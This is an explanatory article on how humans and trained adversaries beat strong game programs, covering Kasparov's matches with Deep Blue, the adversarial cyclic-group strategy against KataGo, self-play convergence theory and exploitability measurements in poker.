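# Can humans exploit AlphaZero-style game systems? Deep Blue, KataGo and the robustness of self-play

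## The question, the games and the two kinds of machine

AlphaZero-style systems are programs that learn board games such as chess and Go by playing against themselves. The strongest play far better than any human in ordinary games, but a person who studies such a system might still find a weakness and use it to win. People have asked for decades whether game machines can be beaten this way, and two episodes show how different the answers can be.

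In February 1996 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost the first game of a six-game match against Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) recounts that he studied the machine's play, found weaknesses and used them to win three of the remaining five games and draw the other two. He lost the 1997 rematch to an improved version. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the team had written a more powerful scoring function for it and taken on more grandmasters as advisers.

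The other episode concerns KataGo, a free Go program by David Wu. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. One author, a Go expert, studied that program's games, copied its strategy by hand and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot, then the strongest bot available on the online Go server KGS. But the trained program is a poor Go player, and another author, a novice, beat it.

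### Anti-computer play and exploits

In both cases a human beat a strong machine by knowing its weaknesses, but the methods differed. Kasparov used anti-computer play, choosing sound moves that led to positions the machine handled badly. A strong human would also have found those moves hard to meet. The other case was an exploit, a repeatable strategy that would lose to ordinary opponents but beats one system, only because that system responds to bad moves with worse ones.

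Wang and colleagues test for an exploit with three players. The adversary is trained to beat one particular system, called the victim. To pass the test, the adversary must beat the victim, the victim must beat some ordinary player, and the ordinary player must beat the adversary. This circular relationship, also found in rock-paper-scissors, is called non-transitivity. Without the test, anyone who trained a stronger Go program than KataGo could claim to have "attacked" KataGo, when their program simply played better Go.

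The answer depends on which of the two is meant. Anti-computer play requires a human who is already close to the machine in strength, because steering the game into awkward positions gives only a modest advantage, which the human must still convert into a win. As machines get stronger, this approach becomes less effective and may stop working. An exploit doesn't require near-equal strength, because a machine that collapses in a certain kind of position can lose even if it is hundreds of rating points stronger than its opponent everywhere else. It is therefore quite possible that no living player could repeat Kasparov's 1996 match win against a modern system, while a fair number of players could beat one with an exploit.

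The border between the two is a little blurred in practice. Wang and colleagues' expert needed real skill to hold enough of the rest of the board for the trick to decide the game. The evidence that the strategy loses to ordinary players comes from the novice's play against the program, not against the expert using the strategy by hand.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue was a search engine, which in computer chess means a program that examines many sequences of moves and scores the resulting positions with hand-written rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the components of one such program, the 2016 version of the open-source Stockfish. According to the paper, Deep Blue had most of the same components, though they differed considerably in detail.

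The scoring function turns a position into a number. The program's makers list the features that matter, such as the pieces on each side, the pawn structure, the safety of the kings and the freedom of the pieces to move. They give each feature a weight, and the score is the weighted sum. For example, using invented figures, a position in which White is a pawn up (+1.0) but has an exposed king (−0.6) scores +0.4 for White. The score is unreliable halfway through an exchange of pieces, so the program first plays out the pending captures and checks, then scores the quiet position that results.

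In looking ahead, the program assumes that each side picks the move that is best for itself. It scores the positions at the end of each line and works backwards, taking the highest score wherever White is to move and the lowest wherever Black is. This method is called minimax search, and alpha-beta pruning avoids much of the work without changing the result. Suppose the program has established that move A gives White at least +0.3, and then finds a reply to move B that leaves White at −1.0. It can skip Black's other replies to B because B is already worse than A.

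Engines of this type also make riskier cuts. They search less deeply after moves that seem unpromising by rules of thumb. They may abandon a line on the assumption that making a move is better than passing the turn, which is usually but not always true in chess.

At the start of a game, Deep Blue used an opening book, a stored collection of opening moves. If the position was in the book, it played the stored move at once. If not, it used a larger database of grandmaster games, and its search gave a bonus to moves that strong players had often played successfully.

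A human who knows this design knows roughly where to look for weaknesses. The score reflects only the features that the makers thought of and weighted properly, and it leaves out any consequence that lies deeper than the search. Schaeffer and Plaat describe computers of the time as notoriously weak in positions where one side has given up material for better-placed pieces. They add that Deep Blue had a reputation for playing much worse in closed positions, where locked pawns slow the game down.

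### How an AlphaZero-style system learns

DeepMind's AlphaZero, described by Silver and colleagues, has no hand-written scoring rules or opening book. DeepMind supplied the rules of the game and a neural network, a very large adjustable function, with random initial settings. The network takes a position and produces two outputs. The policy output, p, gives the probability that each move is best. The value output, v, estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to +1 (a win).

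Training proceeds by self-play. The program plays both sides of a game and runs a search of 800 steps before each move. That search produces its own distribution over moves, π, which tends to be better than the raw policy because it draws on look-ahead. At the end of the game the rules give the actual result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce this quantity over positions from recent games:

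loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows as the value output gets further from the game's result. The second grows as the policy output gets further from the move probabilities produced by the search, so the network gradually learns to produce without searching what previously took a search. The last term, where c is a small constant, discourages extreme parameter values. The adjusted network then plays the next batch of games, and the process repeats. In Go, AlphaZero trained on 21 million games in 34 hours, and 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated those games.

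The trained chess version then played 100 games against the 2016 Stockfish and lost none. The same procedure worked for shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, though *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one of these games cannot play another well.

In self-play, all the training positions come from the system's own games. AlphaZero mixes random noise into the policy at the start of each search so that it occasionally tries unlikely moves, but a kind of position that neither side tends to steer towards can stay rare in the data even after millions of games.

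### How it chooses a move

During a game, the system combines its network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. In each step, called a visit, the system starts at the current position and chooses one move after another until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. It adds that position, runs the network on it and passes the value estimate back up the path. The number of visits per move is the usual measure of how much such a system searches. When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

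One rule decides which way to walk. At every position, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions searched beneath that move, from the perspective of the player to move. P is the probability that the policy output assigns to the move. The small n is the number of visits to the move, and N is the total for all moves available from that position. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration; Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, used 1.1 for KataGo. Q favours moves that have turned out well in the search, and the other term adds weight to moves that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely visited. This added weight shrinks as a move gets more visits.

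An invented example shows the rule at work after 100 visits, so that √N is 10.

| Move | P | n | Q | c · P · √N / (1 + n) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.085 | 0.585 |
| B | 0.299 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.329 | 0.729 |
| C | 0.001 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.106 |

The search visits B next because B looks only slightly worse than A and has had far fewer visits. If the averages stay the same, C will not get its second visit until the search has made more than half a million visits. If C is actually the winning move and its first evaluation was wrong, a search of ordinary length will not discover this.

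The rule chooses the opponent's replies in the same way. The system therefore models its opponent as a copy of itself during search, and it gives very few visits to replies that its own policy rates as highly improbable. This is a sensible way to save computation against a strong, conventional player, but less so against someone who plays such moves on purpose.

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searches 80 thousand chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. They also argue that MCTS suits neural networks because it averages over many evaluations, so individual errors tend to cancel out, whereas minimax carries the largest error straight to the decision. The argument works well for scattered errors, but if a network misjudges a whole family of related positions in the same direction, the average will be wrong too.

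KataGo plays better with more visits per move. With no search, playing directly from its policy output, the network that Wang and colleagues attacked was about as strong as a top-100 European player. They estimate that it passes the best humans by 128 visits and is much stronger than any of them at 4,096. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

The two designs differed most around 2017, when, as Silver and colleagues noted, alpha-beta programs that used neural networks could not yet compete with those that used faster, hand-written scoring. Stockfish now scores positions with a small neural network while keeping its alpha-beta search, and KataGo has moved somewhat in the other direction by adding hand-designed Go knowledge to a learned system. Modern chess engines therefore no longer simply follow Deep Blue's design, and a weakness in one generation does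 not necessarily carry over to the next.

### The Go one needs to know

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones never move once placed. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in a corner. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and removes it from the board.

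A group becomes permanently safe by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture it, but a stone played in either eye would have no liberties, and the other eye would keep the group alive. A group with one eye or none will die unless it connects to a safe group, forms two eyes or captures some of the stones around it. Strong players usually see many moves ahead that a group is dead and leave it on the board, because capturing it early gains nothing.

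A group can also form a ring around enemy stones, making it a cyclic group. Like any other group, it needs two eyes or some other way to avoid capture, and surrounding those stones does not make it safe. The strategy that beat KataGo relies on cyclic groups.

In some positions, the players could take turns capturing a single stone forever. The ko rule forbids the immediate recapture, so a player who wants the stone back must first play elsewhere, ideally making a threat that the opponent has to answer. Superko, a broader rule, bans any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

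A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player gets a point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround, and White gets a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points, for moving second. Human players normally agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The Tromp-Taylor rules, the standard for computer play, skip this step and score the board largely as it stands, so a program that passes too early can lose points it could easily have secured. Wang and colleagues used a slightly modified version of these rules.

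When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with handicap stones on the board. Wang and colleagues believe that a human professional given nine stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

### KataGo

Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, published KataGo in 2019 to reduce the computing power that AlphaZero's method requires. His program starts with random play and learns from no human games. Its main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, or about 1.4 processor-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, had needed about 74 processor-years. KataGo still won 239 of 400 games against ELF with equal search. ELF had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

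The saving comes from several changes to AlphaZero's method. Wu removed them one at a time in shorter runs of about two days and estimated how much longer training would take to reach the same strength without each one.

| What KataGo adds to AlphaZero's method | Training time without it |
|---|---|
| A full search on only a quarter of the moves in self-play and a quick one on the rest, which yields more finished games | 1.37 times as long |
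| A guaranteed minimum of visits for moves under trial, with the wasted visits subtracted before training | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling: layers that feed averages and maxima over the whole board into the network's local calculations | 1.60 times |
| A forecast of the opponent's next reply as an extra training target | 1.30 times |
| Forecasts of the final score and of who will own each point | 1.65 times |
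| Go-specific inputs and two small rules about passing | 1.55 times |

Wu cautions that the factors are approximate. The ownership forecast helps because a win or loss gives the network only one piece of information per game, while a map of who owned each point at the end shows which part of the board it had misjudged.

KataGo's Go-specific inputs include stones with exactly one, two or three liberties, certain forced captures and provably safe areas. The network must infer larger liberty counts from the arrangement of the stones. KataGo also trained a single network on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19 and under varying rules for ko and komi, while most earlier replications handled one board size and one rule set.

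KataGo's training continued after the published run. By the time of Wang and colleagues' main experiments, its networks had been trained for more than 15,000 processor-days, about thirty times the original amount, and it was the strongest Go system available to the public. Professionals and amateurs had practised against it and analysed games with it for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had found the weaknesses they went on to report. KataGo's code and its networks from every stage of training are free to download, so an attacker can run a private copy and test it on any position as often as necessary.

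## What game theory says about self-play and exploitability

A player's record against strong opponents shows how well it does on average. In game theory, exploitability measures how badly the same player could do against an opponent who knew its strategy perfectly, and a player with a strong record can still be highly exploitable.

### Measuring exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. The value of the game is the average result when both sides play perfectly. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against one particular, fixed opponent. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, define a strategy's exploitability as the amount by which it falls short of the value, on average, against its worst-case opponent. From that opponent's side of the board:

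exploitability = (expected payoff of the best response) − (value of the game)

In rock-paper-scissors, scored +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the value of the game is 0 because neither player has an advantage. Suppose someone plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. An opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of games and loses 20%, for an average gain of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per game. Always playing rock would lose 0.1 per game, and always playing scissors would lose 0.2. No mixture of the three moves can do better than the best single move, so always playing paper is the best response and the exploitability is 0.3. A player who picks each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

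Always playing paper is a bad strategy in general, because constant scissors beats it every time. It earns 0.3 here only because this opponent plays too much rock. The even mixture never loses on average, but it only breaks even against the player who favours rock. It is part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker program to depart from equilibrium play because doing so wins more from weak opponents.

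Nobody can compute a best response to KataGo, because Go has about 10^172 possible positions. But any opponent's results set a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, since a best response must do at least as well. Wang and colleagues' trained adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the adversary's average payoff was 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946. Assuming it played each colour equally often, any advantage of one colour cancels out and the value of the game is 0. KataGo's exploitability at that setting is therefore at least 0.946, give or take 0.02 for chance, out of a maximum of 1.

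A failed attack proves much less. Constant rock loses to the player who favours rock, and that player is still exploitable.

Exploitability is also a crude measure in Go, because it can only be 0 or 1 for a program that always plays the same move in the same position. A komi of 7.5 rules out draws, so perfect play wins for one of the colours. If the program can lose with that colour, an opponent who knew all its replies in advance could beat it every time with either colour, and its exploitability is 1. Otherwise it is 0. Every real program almost certainly scores 1, because perfect play is far out of reach. Programs differ in how hard it is to find a winning strategy against them and how simple that strategy is, which is why Wang and colleagues measured the computing time their adversaries needed as well as their win rates.

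### Self-play that converges

Wang and colleagues note that one might expect self-play to remove such weaknesses, since the system trains entirely against an opponent that is trying to beat it. Mathematicians have proved that some idealised forms of self-play do remove them.

The oldest such method is fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951. In every round, each player chooses the best reply to the overall mixture of strategies the opponent has played so far. *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951) proved that in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the payoff that each player's average strategy guarantees approaches the value of the game, so the exploitability of that strategy shrinks towards zero.

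Rock-paper-scissors shows how this happens. Suppose both players start with rock and, when two moves look equally good, stay with the one they are already playing. They then always make the same move as each other, in longer and longer streaks.

| Streak | Length | Games so far | Rock / paper / scissors so far | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 |
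| Paper | 3 | 4 | 1 / 3 / 0 | 0.50 |
| Scissors | 6 | 10 | 1 / 3 / 6 | 0.30 |
| Rock | 9 | 19 | 10 / 3 / 6 | 0.21 |
| Paper | 12 | 31 | 10 / 15 / 6 | 0.16 |
| Scissors | 15 | 46 | 10 / 15 / 21 | 0.13 |

After 100 streaks and 14,851 games, the last figure would be 0.007. But at every point each player is repeating a single move, which an opponent could beat every time. Only the average over the whole history improves, so a program that kept only its latest strategy could still be beaten every time.

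Convergence can also be very slow. In the example, exploitability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√t after t games, so halving it takes four times as many games. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at least this fast in every zero-sum game. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) extends a recent counterexample and constructs a family of games with ever slower convergence, showing that no such minimum rate exists. In one of these games, with 76 moves per player, halving the distance from equilibrium takes about 256 times as many rounds.

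The general guarantee from Robinson's proof is weaker still, and it gets worse as the number of strategies grows. A strategy here is a complete plan with a move for every position, and even noughts and crosses has more than 10^567 of them, according to *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020). *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that later researchers adapted the method to games of many moves under the name fictitious self-play. A program no longer has to list every strategy, but the proofs still assume conditions that training on full-sized Go does not meet.

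Unlike fictitious play, AlphaZero-style training uses recent games rather than the system's whole history. Each update also makes the policy only somewhat better in the positions those games reached, whereas fictitious play uses an exact best reply. Robinson's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee anything about KataGo.

### Self-play that goes in circles

In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) analyse the simplest form of self-play, in which each new version of a program learns to beat the one before it. They point out that this method implicitly assumes that a version which beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. A program that starts with rock learns paper, then scissors, then rock again, so it returns to its starting point even though each version beats the one before it.

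Self-play is an excellent method when a single number can describe each player's skill. The Elo rating system, used in chess and Go, assigns each player such a number and predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If these ratings fully described skill, beating a stronger player would always mean progress. Self-play would also supply opponents of the right strength at every stage, whereas a program that trained against one weak opponent would soon win every game and stop improving.

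Real games are partly transitive and partly cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any game of this type splits into a transitive part, which ratings capture, and a cyclic part, in which each player's wins and losses average out to zero. In an invented three-player example with both parts, A beats B by an average of 0.5 per game, B beats C by 0.5, and A beats C by only 0.1.

| Match | Actual margin | Margin from ratings of 0.2, 0 and −0.2 | Left over |
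|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| B against C | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| A against C | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |

The leftover column is a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.3. The wins and losses alone give a consistent ranking, so they don't reveal this cycle.

The split also depends on which players are in the table. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a player who seems outclassed may belong to a cycle that nobody has seen in full. For example, KataGo's results against people and other programs fitted a ranking well, and the cycle only appeared once a program trained to beat KataGo was added to the table.

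### Do cycles fade as players improve?

Balduzzi and colleagues associate cycles mainly with games of simultaneous moves or hidden information, and they cite chess and Go as successes for self-play. Czarnecki and colleagues give a reason to expect that success to last. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of non-transitivity. The few strategies that lose to everything are at the bottom. The middle is very wide, with many styles that beat one another in cycles, and the top narrows towards perfect play. On this view, self-play may cycle early in training, but it should meet fewer cycles as it gets stronger.

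Czarnecki and colleagues have a proof for the wide middle. Two Go players could use their early moves as a code, each placing stones on their own half of the board in an order that spells out an identity number. They then look up the winner in a table agreed in advance, and the loser resigns. With 180 points on each half, the code can distinguish at least 2^1000 strategies, and the table can arrange them in a cycle of that length. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would play like this. The construction shows that huge cycles exist among weak strategies, but it leaves open what happens among strong ones.

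The evidence for the narrow top is experimental. For most of the games they studied, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players by running standard search programs at many depths and with different random seeds, including some that tried to lose. They computed the result of every pairing and sorted the players into clusters. The first cluster contains the players in the equilibrium mixture, the second contains those in the equilibrium mixture after the first cluster is removed, and so on. A large cluster means that many styles of similar strength counter one another. In all the real games they tested, clusters were largest at medium strength and shrank towards the top.

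Human games show the same pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds, across a billion games, that cycles are most common at middle ratings and rarer among strong players. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

Wang and colleagues contrast their result with this picture, since their adversary beats a system far above human strength but loses to amateurs. The conflict arises partly because the earlier studies sampled only people trying to win and search programs of varying depth. None of these players had trained for thousands of processor-days to defeat one particular opponent. The earlier experiments also used a 3-by-3 Go board, which is too small for the large groups that the cyclic attack needs.

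The formal claim does not rule out upsets either. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that each cluster as a whole does at least as well as any lower one, but they state that an individual player in a higher cluster may lose to one in a lower cluster. They also caution that a learning algorithm may find strategies that meet its training goal but are still highly exploitable. Human players had already found exploits in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. So the spinning top may well describe how people and ordinary programs fare against each other, but it is a poor reason to assume that no weak opponent can beat a strong program.

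### Why perfect play in chess and Go needs no randomness

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the same choice is exploitable and can fix this by randomising. Chess and Go are different because the players take turns and can see every previous move. Bowling and colleagues credit Ernst Zermelo with proving in 1913 that finite two-player zero-sum games of this kind are solvable.

This is the same reasoning as minimax search, but it starts from the end of the game instead of a limited depth. Working back to the empty board gives every position a definite result and at least one best move. A player who always makes those moves is guaranteed at least the starting position's result, even if the opponent knows the whole strategy in advance.

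A program that loses to an exploit in Go has therefore misjudged a position and chosen a move that perfect play would have rejected. Being less predictable would not have made that move correct. Some randomness would help against an opponent who memorised one winning game and replayed it, but it would do little against an opponent who can reach many related positions that the program misjudges, because the program would then be choosing at random among moves it had evaluated wrongly.

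Imperfect players can still beat one another in a cycle, since each can have different weaknesses. Self-play could in principle remove all of these weaknesses, but some kinds of position rarely come up in its games. Wang and colleagues reason that self-play will already have found the easy exploits and trained the system against them. The remaining exploits probably lie in those rare positions, which ordinary opponents seldom reach either.

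### Measurements from poker

Poker players hide their cards, so perfect play requires randomness. A player who always bluffs with the same hands gives those hands away. Researchers can measure exploitability exactly in some forms of poker, which nobody can do for Go, and compare it with results in ordinary matches.

Bowling and colleagues, in an extended version of their 2015 article, studied heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes and about 3 × 10^14 decision points. Their program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb), the big blind being the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards. Even a perfect opponent would therefore win less than one big blind from it per thousand hands on average. The researchers chose 1 mbb as their target because someone who played the perfect counter-strategy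 for 12 hours a day over 70 years, at 200 hands an hour, still could not reliably tell such a program from a flawless one.

Cepheus also learned by self-play. At each decision point, the training program kept a running total of how much more each alternative would have earned and favoured those with positive totals. Unlike AlphaZero-style training, it worked through the entire game tree in each of its 1,579 rounds, including situations that rarely arise in play. This took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers, and nobody could do the same for Go.

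Bowling and colleagues then measured how much each of several older poker programs loses to a perfect exploiter and how much it loses to Cepheus, which plays almost perfectly but doesn't adapt to its opponent.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb per hand) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 23 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
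| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Polaris narrowly beat human professionals in 2008, although a perfect exploiter would have won an average of nearly a quarter of a big blind per hand from it. Hyperborean improved in match play between 2008 and 2009, but its exploitability rose by two thirds. Its makers had switched to a method that solved the game in separate fragments, which allowed finer detail but gave no worst-case guarantee. Ordinary matches would not have exposed the problem, and even 100,000 hands leave a margin of error of 31 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand, more than any program in the table lost to Cepheus.

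In no-limit hold'em, players may bet any amount they have, and the version used in computer competitions has more than 10^160 decision points, too many to calculate a program's exploitability exactly. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, therefore built an attacker to set a lower bound, much as Wang and colleagues later did for Go. The attacker has access to the target's strategy and uses it to work out how likely the target is to hold each of the 1,326 possible hands. It then makes the bet that looks best, assuming neither side will raise again. Its play is crude but legal, so the true best response must win at least as much.

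In the 2016 poker competition, the top three programs beat one another by less than 24 mbb per hand. Lisý and Bowling tested two of those three and two earlier competition programs, and their attacker won more than 3,180 mbb per hand from each. A program that folded every hand would lose only 750 mbb per hand. Lisý and Bowling traced most of the loss to the programs treating similar hands as identical to make the game small enough to solve. The attacker could tell those hands apart and profited from it. The less exploitable of the two 2016 programs had lost its match against the other.

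Lisý and Bowling also found limits to this kind of test. They attacked a program that kept every hand distinct but considered only a few bet sizes. Limited to those sizes, their attacker lost 536 mbb per hand, although an exact calculation showed that a best response under the same restriction would win 90. When the attacker could choose from 56 sizes in the last two betting rounds, it won 2,403.

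## Humans against Deep Blue and other search engines

Nobody has calculated how exploitable Deep Blue was. It played twelve match games against Kasparov in 1996 and 1997 and never competed again, so the evidence is the games and both sides' accounts of them. Kasparov's anti-computer play worked in 1996, but much the same approach failed a year later. Exploits in the strict sense are rare among search engines, and the clearest case comes from shogi.

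### The 1996 match

Deep Blue won the first game in 37 moves, the first time a computer had beaten a world champion in regulation play (Maclean's, 1996). Kasparov won the next day, drew games 3 and 4, and won games 5 and 6 to take the match 4–2.

Kasparov, in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, describes his surprise in game 1 when Deep Blue gave up a pawn to break up his pawn structure and open the board. He had assumed that a computer would never do this without a forced way to regain the pawn. He later learned that Deep Blue had one, because its search had extended six moves ahead, to where it regained the pawn. Near the end of the game, Kasparov attacked Deep Blue's king. C. J. Tan, manager of the IBM team, told Horgan in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that the machine had calculated every line and could ignore the threat. Tan added that the defeat led Kasparov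 to change his style and strategy.

From game 2 onwards, Kasparov avoided open fights. His main idea was to give Deep Blue nothing concrete to calculate towards. He wrote that the machine drifted without a plan if it couldn't find a way to win material, attack the king or meet one of its other programmed priorities. He also once changed the order of moves in a well-known opening. Deep Blue could not match the new position to similar ones in its database, so it had to start calculating, and it found no good plan. A human opponent would have judged the change meaningless and carried on.

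The method worked best in Game 6, in which Kasparov had White. Between moves 20 and 30 he pushed his pawns on the left side of the board to a5, b6 and c5. (Chess players name a square by its column, a to h from White's left, and its row, 1 to 8 from White's side.) The advance won no material. But Deep Blue had moved a rook back to the corner, a8, and on move 30 its bishop retreated to b8, beside the rook. White pawns now guarded every square that either piece could move to.

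Kasparov then played on the rest of the board with what amounted to an extra rook and bishop. When the IBM team resigned on move 43, each side still had a queen, two rooks and a bishop, and Deep Blue was a pawn ahead. A simple count of material would have favoured Deep Blue, even though its position was completely lost. Its scoring function did consider how freely the pieces could move, but the trap took ten moves to build. Tan told Horgan that the machine examined all possible moves to a depth of 12 plies (six moves by each player) and only some lines further.

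This method didn't require bad moves, since gaining space and shutting in the opponent's pieces is good chess against anyone. But it wasn't reliable enough for Kasparov to count on it. Early in game 5, with the match tied 2–2, he offered a draw, which would have left the players level going into the last game. The IBM team declined, and he went on to win the game.

Kasparov probably faced nearly the same program throughout the match. The rules allowed the team to patch weaknesses between games, but Murray Campbell, the team's best chess player, told Horgan that it had not done so, because there was too little time to test changes properly. Some news reports blamed the loss of game 2 on tinkering with the program after game 1, but Campbell said this had no influence.

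### What IBM changed

The team had expected opponents to play this way. In *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu called Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches. Each opponent plays the machine only once in a tournament, but in a match a grandmaster can study its mistakes and try to provoke them again. Hsu, who designed the chess chips, therefore wanted a scoring term for every known computer weakness and connections for extra hardware in case new weaknesses appeared.

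For the rematch, the team roughly doubled the machine's speed. Hsu describes a system of 480 chess chips attached to a 30-node IBM supercomputer, averaging about 200 million positions per second. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017), Campbell gave a range of 100 to 200 million, depending on the position. The search usually reached six to eight moves by each side, and 20 or more in some lines.

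The work on the scoring function probably mattered more. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin joined the team full-time in August 1996, played many positions against the machine, and filled notebooks with those it handled badly. The programmers then tried to turn each observation into a rule. For example, *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997) reports that whenever Deep Blue could exchange pawns to open a column for a rook, it did so too early. Benjamin's remedy was to award points for a rook on that column while the pawns were still there, so that the program no longer had to open the column to get the points.

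This is a manual version of the adversarial testing that researchers now do. A strong player looks for positions that the machine misjudges, and its makers correct the errors before anyone else can exploit them. The method was limited because part of Deep Blue's scoring was fixed in its chips, and Campbell said that the team couldn't easily repair some of the problems it found.

### The 1997 rematch

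Kasparov prepared for the version of Deep Blue he had already beaten. His *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch* summarises the accepted anti-computer strategy of the time: avoid an early clash, play slowly, outmanoeuvre the machine, let it make positional mistakes, and make no tactical errors once the fighting starts. He also chose unusual openings so that Deep Blue would run out of stored moves as early as possible.

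| Game | Kasparov's colour | His approach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Quiet opening, then a rook for a bishop and a pawn | Won |
| 2 | Black | Closed, passive line of the Spanish opening | Lost |
| 3 | White | 1.d3, a first move rarely seen at this level | Drawn |
| 4 | Black | A defence he had never played in tournaments | Drawn |
| 5 | White | Another quiet opening | Drawn |
| 6 | Black | Caro-Kann Defence, which he rarely played | Lost in 19 moves |

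Game 1 went as Kasparov had hoped, although later analysis showed that Deep Blue could have drawn after the exchange of queens. In game 2 he again got what he wanted from the opening. According to Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich in *A New Era*, he chose the variation so that the computer would not find it in its database. The position was also closed, and Deep Blue was supposed to play closed positions badly.

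The move list in Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* shows how much had changed. After 23 moves, white and black pawns blocked each other on four neighbouring columns, b to e. Deep Blue had one useful pawn exchange, on the left edge. It prepared this exchange on move 19, then placed both rooks behind the pawn before making the exchange on move 36. Benjamin had worked on exactly this kind of position, and the machine now handled it as a grandmaster would. Schaeffer and Plaat found no obvious error by Kasparov in the game, only a series of passive moves.

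On move 37 Deep Blue could have sent its queen in to win material, but it made a quiet bishop move instead. Kasparov found this so unlike a computer that he suggested a human had intervened. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the move, rather than the usual three, because its search had found that the queen move gave Black good counterplay. The bishop move kept the advantage without that drawback. Campbell said in 2005 that modern programs, given enough time, reproduce practically every move Deep Blue played (*Oral History of Murray Campbell*, Computer History Museum, 2006).

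Kasparov also reached positions that were awkward for the machine in the next three games, but he won none of them. In game 4 Deep Blue again played without a plan and let him gain a large advantage, but he missed at least one win in the ending. In game 5 many of the experts watching expected him to win, but the machine held the draw. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had played the better chess over the match but failed to convert his chances.

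Game 6 may contain the match's only attempt at an exploit. On his seventh move Kasparov played a pawn to h6, which allows White to give up a knight for a very strong attack. By his later account, quoted by Chessprogramming wiki, he knew this but expected the machine to retreat, because computers did not sacrifice a piece for a pawn without seeing a concrete gain. If so, he chose a bad move because he expected this particular opponent to answer it wrongly. But the sacrifice was in Deep Blue's opening book, so the machine did not have to calculate it. Miguel Illescas, one of the team's grandmasters, later recalled that the team had worked on that variation the same morning. Schaeffer and Plaat, who wrote shortly after the match, thought it more likely that Kasparov had played two moves in the wrong order.

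The team adjusted the program between games, which it had not done in 1996. Kasparov wrote that IBM claimed to have software for changing the program's style during the match and its evaluation from one game to the next. A weakness he found in one game could therefore be gone by the next, and he had no other games by the new version to search for more.

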